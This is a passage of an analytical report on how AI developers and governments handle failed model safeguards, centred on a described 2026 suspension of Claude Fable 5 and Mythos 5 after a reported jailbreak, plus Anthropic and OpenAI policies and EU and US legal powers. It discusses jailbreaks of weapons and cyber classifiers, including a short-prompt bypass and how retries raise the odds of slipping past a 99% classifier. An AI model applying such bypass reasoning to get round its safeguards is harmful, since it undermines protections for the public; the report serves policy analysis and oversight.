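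Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for future models by itself. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The last reason is competition. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

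These are good reasons not to promise, alone and unconditionally, to meet standards that may be impossible. They are much weaker reasons for dropping the withdrawal promise, which Anthropic did not discuss in its explanation. That promise concerned ASL-3, the level the company had found feasible and affordable. The argument from competition also applies less well to withdrawing a model than to pausing training. A company that suspends one product for a week while it repairs a classifier loses revenue and perhaps customers, but its researchers can keep working. Some of those customers may switch to a rival with worse safeguards, which would reduce safety. Anthropic could have addressed this by keeping both the promise and its old exception for reckless competitors.

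Critics of the rewrite disagree about how much it matters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI values the Risk Reports and the new roadmap of safety goals, but points out that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI thinks that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

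The honesty argument is persuasive for a promise that a company expects to break, but it is less clear that Anthropic expected to break its promise to withdraw models. It had said that it would rarely need to withdraw one, which would make the promise easy to keep. Perhaps the company came to expect more withdrawals, but it hasn't said so.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a roadmap goal that by January 2027 it would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, based on the automated attack system described earlier. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, which illustrates GovAI's point about self-reporting. Still, the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have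 publicly failed it, unlike a commitment to "strongly consider" an action. Reaching the goal also makes a withdrawal rule more useful, because a company that finds more jailbreaks has to decide more often what to do about them.

Outsiders now have somewhat more access than in February. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators may learn of a failed safeguard long before it appears in a report.

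The blogger thezvi is harsher in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He is criticizing the company's general strategy rather than the text of version 3.0, but his criticism is relevant to the policy because Anthropic relies partly on its own example to spread its industry recommendations. He objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, so competitors copy the racing along with the safety practices. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and that Anthropic sometimes, though not always, does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

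Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence in its favour. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei described the postponement as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. As far as the public text of its policy shows, nothing required the company to take either step. But holding back a new model that nobody outside the company uses yet is easier than taking one away from customers.

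### OpenAI's condition for release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets capability thresholds in several fields, including cybersecurity. OpenAI will not deploy models capable enough to pose a risk of severe harm "until we've built safeguards to sufficiently minimize" that risk. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

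Because the framework covers cybersecurity, a jailbreak that unlocks hacking could undermine the basis for releasing an OpenAI model. Whether the rule just quoted would then require OpenAI to withdraw the model depends on what "deploy" means. If it means only the initial release, OpenAI meets the condition on launch day and a later jailbreak doesn't change that. If deployment continues for as long as the company serves the model, OpenAI would break its own rule by serving it with broken safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the same ambiguity in its commitment not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A developer could remove the ambiguity by writing "deploy or continue to deploy".

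OpenAI began to revise its rules in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the framework.

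OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. Bypassing them would matter more than bypassing those of an earlier, weaker model, because an attacker could then do more with Astra.

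By November OpenAI was describing a process in which a model moves from research to use by employees and then to use by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Like Anthropic's pause in November, that decision kept a model from reaching the public rather than withdrawing one already released.

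### The policies compared

The table compares three versions of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's framework. "No provision" means the policy has no rule on that point for a deployed model whose safeguards have failed. The OpenAI row gives the company's condition for releasing a model, not a rule for withdrawing one.

| Policy | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Deadline | Condition for restoring access | Public notice |
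|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic can't implement immediately; arguably also safeguards that fail | Interim measures, then withdrawal if they are inadequate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Promptly" | Anthropic can meet the ASL-3 deployment standard | No provision; the board and the Trust see the plan for interim measures |
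| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No provision | No provision for withdrawal; Anthropic must report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No provision | No provision | Generally in the next Risk Report, every three to six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No provision | As in version 3.0; Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No provision | No provision | As in version 3.0, but a report may omit the last 30 days |
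| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), rule for release | A model is capable enough to pose a risk of severe harm | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Before deployment | Applies to release: sufficient safeguards | Findings published with each frontier model release |

The 30-day allowance in version 3.4 lengthens the time the public could wait to learn of a jailbreak from a Risk Report to about seven months. If a jailbreak appears just after one report's coverage ends, Anthropic can publish that report up to 30 days later without mentioning the jailbreak, and the next report up to six months after that.

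### Whether the permission is still conditional

Every policy in the table makes the first release depend on some judgement about safeguards or risk. It is harder to say whether permission to release a model remains conditional if the developer never states what would end it.

Under version 3.4, the developer can withdraw a model whenever it likes, but the policy does not say what would lead it to do so. The permission to deploy is therefore revocable rather than conditional. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could read a report of a jailbreak, conclude that the risks now outweigh the benefits, and take the model offline the same day. They may well act faster than officials working through a list of criteria.

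The difference matters most to people outside the company. Suppose a universal jailbreak for biological weapons stays open for three months, no interim measure works, and the model remains online. Under version 2.2, on the broad reading, a critic could cite section 6.2 and say that Anthropic had broken its promise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would probably have complied with its policy if its classifiers were still as robust as the first ones, it reported the problem in its next Risk Report, and it explained why the benefits still justified the risk. The critic could then only disagree with that judgment. Staff who wanted to withdraw the model would be in a similar position, since they would have to persuade the company that the risk outweighed the benefits while the model was earning money.

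A badly chosen fixed condition could force a developer to withdraw a useful model over a harmless jailbreak, and a developer that feared this might grade its jailbreaks too leniently or avoid looking for them. Anthropic has also found that detailed lists of required safeguards become too rigid as the technology changes. But a condition doesn't have to be detailed or strict. A developer could promise to suspend public access if a universal jailbreak for weapons is still unfixed after a stated number of days and no interim measure works, and to restore access once the repaired safeguards pass a new test. Version 2.2 already had most of this, but lacked the number of days and a clear statement that jailbreaks counted.

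Amodei writes that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has set conditions for releasing a model but has left the company to decide whether to withdraw it if its safeguards fail after launch. When the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June, the policy did not require Anthropic to take the model offline, and it gave the government no standard for judging whether the company should already have done so.

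## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had taken both offline by Friday night. The US government forced the shutdown with an export control directive, which it normally uses to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. Most accounts of the decision rely on anonymous sources, and several of the technical facts come only from Anthropic.

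### Before and at the launch

Anthropic and the government were already at odds over who could use the company's strongest models. In April Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to a dozen US partners so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), about 40 more US companies joined the programme, and the government then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China.

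According to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls over that company's access around the start of June. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that Anthropic had ended the access without any such threat. Both accounts appear in its *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

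Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to offer a model of this class to everyone. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. The company said that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It claimed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model.

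One outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of thumb used earlier for such contests, that result rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. The tests also provide little evidence about narrow jailbreaks, and the jailbreak that led to the suspension was narrow, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Depending on which account is correct, the government either reversed its own approval within days or overrode a decision that Anthropic alone had made.

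### What Amazon found

People began claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5 almost at once. By the morning of 12 June, OffSeq's threat database had picked up a SecurityWeek article in which Anthropic disputed one such claim (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, 2026). That evening, Anthropic said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings, with no help that only a Mythos model could give. This statement could not cover jailbreaks that people had found but not disclosed to the company.

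Amazon's researchers had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and write one exploit demonstration. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the researchers' report. According to Fortune (2026), she found that the bypass took a three-word prompt. According to an Atlantic interview quoted by Willison (2026), some manual steps followed, the researchers were using deliberately insecure code, and Moussouris thought the model had worked as intended. She said Anthropic was not paying her.

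*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) summarises press coverage saying officials were concerned that the bypass opened up the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Anthropic says that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. Moussouris's account supports Anthropic on what the researchers did, but not on what else the technique could have found.

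Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. The only source for its comparison with eight of them is its own brief account, which doesn't give the number of attempts each model needed. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code, which officials were likely to find more worrying, in its account of 30 June. On 12 June, though, the company had only verbal evidence and was inferring which report had led to the order.

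### How the report reached the government

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it on Thursday, 11 June, during a call with White House officials planned for another subject. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. People familiar with Amazon say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports.

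Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or because the White House had asked.

Amazon's motives are hard to read because it has several interests in Anthropic. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, and also sells competing models. Amazon might gain as a competitor from the shutdown of Fable 5, but it would lose as an investor with billions of dollars in the company. Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to such an order.

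### The directive and the shutdown

Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. According to a source at the company, in the decisive call at 1 p.m. on Friday they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

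In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He did so because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. The company complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

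The stated reason helps explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic protected that model mainly by restricting who could use it, so the reason to restrict it further was a fear that the wrong people might gain access, not the bypass of Fable 5's classifiers. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. The jailbreak probably prompted the order, but it wasn't the only reason for it.

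The order covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The vetted organisations using Mythos 5 presumably had foreign staff as well. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not mention. Its other models kept running, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which made the shutdown less disruptive than losing the whole service.

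### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the fullest official account the next day. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Anthropic and the administration disagree on most of the details.

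| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company | The government had given no sign before Friday that it saw a security threat |
| What the government asked for | A repair or a withdrawal | Removal of both models within 90 minutes |
| Response to the bypass | Amodei called it not serious and refused to act | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
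| Seriousness | A bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition | The bypass exposed routine defensive work that weaker models can do |
| Chinese access to Mythos | Part of the reason, according to Albergotti's source | The White House never raised it in these talks |

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. Officials could have spent hours on the phone on Friday without having warned Anthropic earlier in the week. Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model while offering to work on a fix. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says he told officials the flaw was limited and specific.

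If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic could not realistically have made a proper repair. Its 2025 experiment suggests that building and testing a new classifier would have taken all of that time, leaving no time to deploy it. The company could have widened the safety margin faster, but requests that resembled ordinary debugging would have been hard to block without also blocking much of the programming that people use Fable 5 for.

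Anthropic could have paused access voluntarily, since it managed a full shutdown that same evening. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That source had an interest in blaming Anthropic, but a pause of a few days would have hurt the company far less than what followed. Anthropic resisted because of the precedent a pause would set. It expected many minor jailbreaks, and a developer that pauses a model for every narrow jailbreak will pause often.

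### Independent views and the charge of politics

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. More than 80 had signed an open letter against the order by Sunday, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 two days later. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories accepted that the models could find vulnerabilities and write working exploits, but argued that other models could too. They argued mainly that defenders are worse off without such tools. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that security improves when defenders find the same flaws as attackers and fix them faster.

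Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is more sympathetic to the concern behind the order. It accepts that the new models may well be better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos was justified. Once a model is public, however, people can get past its guardrails, and Stratechery writes that this apparently happened here. That is a reason for caution about Fable 5 even if Amazon's results were harmless.

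Others thought the order was political. The Atlantic article that Willison quotes had a headline about the White House's "war" against Anthropic. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and declaring the company a supply chain risk. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. He denied that the earlier disputes had played any part in the order, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

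There is stronger evidence that mistrust shaped the response than that it caused the concern. The concern had other sources, including a major investor in Anthropic, at least five other companies and the National Security Agency. But the officials who spoke to Axios complained at length about Anthropic's tone, and one source familiar with the administration's thinking said that an "attitude fix" might be enough to resolve the dispute, which suggests that the dispute was not purely technical.

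The order also applied to only one company, although the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a more serious kind of bypass than the one Amazon reported. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This reason is coherent, since the harm a bypass can cause is limited by what the model can do. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was meant to answer this argument by showing that the bypass Amazon reported had exposed nothing above the level of those models.

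S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had denied to a House committee that he acted on a phone call. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and said none had to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing body. S&P Global did not report him describing what CAISI had found about Fable 5 before the order.

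### From impasse to return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but by Thursday Politico was reporting a possible deal under which the two sides would develop a way to judge how serious future jailbreaks were. This was more achievable because it did not require preventing every jailbreak.

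The people involved may have mattered too. The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, a summary of Politico's reporting, describes long calls between Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. Lutnick had addressed the order of 12 June to Amodei, but according to Cyber Security News (2026), he sent Brown the letter that ended it.

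Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. Anthropic restored access to it for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5. The government could check the list of organisations that would use Mythos 5, whereas for Fable 5 it had to trust a classifier to handle requests from anyone in the world. The nationality rule had led to the complete shutdown, but the exemption for foreign employees suggests that the government was willing to drop it inside organisations it trusted.

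On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, in which he referred to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. The official reason for lifting the order therefore matched the official reason for imposing it. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services and said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it more widely but said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners.

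### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Someone who can retry has a better chance of getting through than the 99% figure implies. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Monitoring should flag an account with that many blocked requests, so the classifier doesn't have to stop every attempt alone. The 99% figure also applies only to the specific technique Amazon reported. Peng and colleagues found that their best repair worked less well against altered versions of an attack than against further examples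 of the original, and Anthropic did not publish a separate figure for variants.

In its defence, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, yet requests that the new classifier blocks now go to Opus 4.8. If that comparison is right, a blocked user may get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards intervene. The classifier would then do little about the results in Amazon's report. It would be useful mainly if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that only Fable 5 has, which Anthropic says did not happen.

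Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more. It promised to reduce these errors over time.

CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards is known only from Anthropic's account. If that account is accurate, the order is harder to explain as a response to weak safeguards, since the government's own testers thought well of the original ones. The testers could still have considered the model so capable that even a small safeguard failure was too risky, or the government could have been worried mainly about who had access to Mythos.

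### The terms of return

Neither side published a list of formal conditions. Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and Lutnick's quoted announcement mentioned only the new evaluation of diversion risks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced the new classifier together with several commitments to the government:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and the safeguards before a broad release.
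- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will show the government its reports on threats before publishing them and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

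Anthropic said that some of these commitments built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of them resulted from the suspension. The promise to notify the government about "significant" jailbreaks is the most relevant to what went wrong in June, when officials heard about the bypass from Amazon. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it considered this one minor, so it might not have reported it even under this commitment.

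### Lessons for later withdrawals

Shutting down a model that runs on the developer's own systems was quick, but it took 18 days for the controls to end and another day for users to regain access. Part of the delay was technical work on the classifier, but officials and the company also had to work out what would be good enough. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, a withdrawn model could return once it met the required standard, but the June order required Anthropic to get a licence and set no published technical test.

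The episode is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would withdraw a model over a jailbreak it considered serious. Its policy had no rule that applied, and the company judged this jailbreak to be minor and kept the model online until the government intervened. That was consistent with the tolerant reading of a release permission, under which developers expect narrow jailbreaks and rely on repairing them. Even the strict reading would not have required withdrawal if Anthropic was right that the bypass reached only harmless work inside the safety margin. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also implies that *s*, the share of attackers who could do the same with another tool, is close to 1, so the earlier formula gives a benefit of withdrawal close to zero.

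The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how far the bypass reached. A cautious regulator might reasonably want a dangerous model offline for a day or two while experts find out. That argument weakens with each further day, and it would have been more convincing if officials had given Anthropic their evidence in writing at the start.

Anthropic's warning that the same standard would halt all new releases was somewhat exaggerated. Officials said they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above, so the standard would not have affected most models on the market. But it will cover more models each year as other developers catch up, unless the government raises that level. If any narrow jailbreak is then enough for a withdrawal, the standard may halt nearly as many releases as Anthropic feared.

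The scope of the order also fitted the jailbreak poorly, because a bypass works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the order by keeping Fable 5 online only for US citizens, all of whom could still have used the bypass. The order closed the bypass completely only because the company couldn't tell its users apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider controls for checking the nationality of their users. Such checks would make a future order of this kind less disruptive, but also less effective against a jailbreak.

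## Government powers to restrict or withdraw a model

No federal statute expressly lets a US official take a model offline because its safeguards have failed. The Commerce Department relied on export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The European Union has had a power written for AI models since 2 August 2026, but by then the US order had cut off European users and been lifted. California officials are now asking their legislature for such a power.

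### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole authority over general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the Commission delegates this role to the AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act under the EU's product safety rules.

If a provider's safeguards failed, officials could proceed as follows:

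1. The Commission asks the provider for documents. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, it must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. The AI Office evaluates the model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
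4. The Commission requests measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request "mitigation measures", such as a better classifier, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the Union as a whole. It lists withdrawal separately, without that condition, and requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires more evidence for requesting a repair than for requesting a withdrawal. A court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the Act leaves the standard of proof for withdrawal unclear.

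If a provider ignores a request to restrict or withdraw a model, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights as sellers of ordinary products, who normally get at least ten working days to respond before authorities act. In urgent cases, authorities can act first and hear the seller afterwards. A provider can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. Article 93 has no procedure for lifting a withdrawal, although the Commission could use binding commitments to set the terms for a model's return.

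The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers its model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it later has reason to think that a serious jailbreak has undermined this explanation. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must bring them back down, which may require restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Anthropic's current safety policy has no equivalent. But under the Code, the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether it meets them, at least until the AI Office disagrees.

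The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are too new to have much of a record. The nearest European precedent comes from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority imposed the restriction before negotiating, as the US government did with Anthropic, but it then published its conditions for lifting it. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks after the order, once it had made changes such as clearer privacy notices.

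### Export controls as a recall

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation required for a new regulation. The letter amounts to a recall if the company can't tell which customers it covers, because the company must then stop serving all of them until it gets a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

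Such letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, often before announcing a public rule. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

The order applied to all foreign nationals, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule Commerce cited as its legal basis covers only military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

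The main legal dispute is whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect mainly the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
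- **Dangerous answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes some of what a model writes about cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking all foreign access only if the model's safeguards couldn't be trusted to stop them.
- **Any use of the running model.** This is the broadest theory and the hardest to defend, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

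The Harvard essay concentrates on the third theory. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay responds that people can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

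That comparison is persuasive, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so future challengers would probably have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

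In November 2026 BIS extended its rules to cover remote access to chips, though not to models. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had lobbied for a law to extend its authority. The House passed such a bill in January. BIS's earlier advice and lobbying suggest that it doubted whether it already had the authority.

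The same rule removed model weights from the list of controlled technology. They had been listed since January 2025, and the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the listing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November. A private letter may therefore still be the government's most practical way to restrict a model quickly through export law, but the legality of such a letter is as uncertain as it was in June.

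### The June executive order and the September accord

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a gentler process. Officials would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The process applies before release, so it offers little help when safeguards fail afterwards.

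Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework's details. The administration reportedly finished them early that month but did not publish them. Conner writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear in October which models they covered. Hess writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) that open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt. The exemption would apply to models that no government can recall once someone has downloaded them.

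The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. In late June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its model Sol to roughly 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web calls this the first launch of a leading US model under a government-managed access list, and quotes an unnamed AI executive calling the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. A competitor had just lost two models in an evening, which probably made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

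On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work and fix any problems, and to accept outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Under the accord, an auditor might discover a failed safeguard, but the company would still decide whether to withdraw the model. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027.

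### Duties to report an incident

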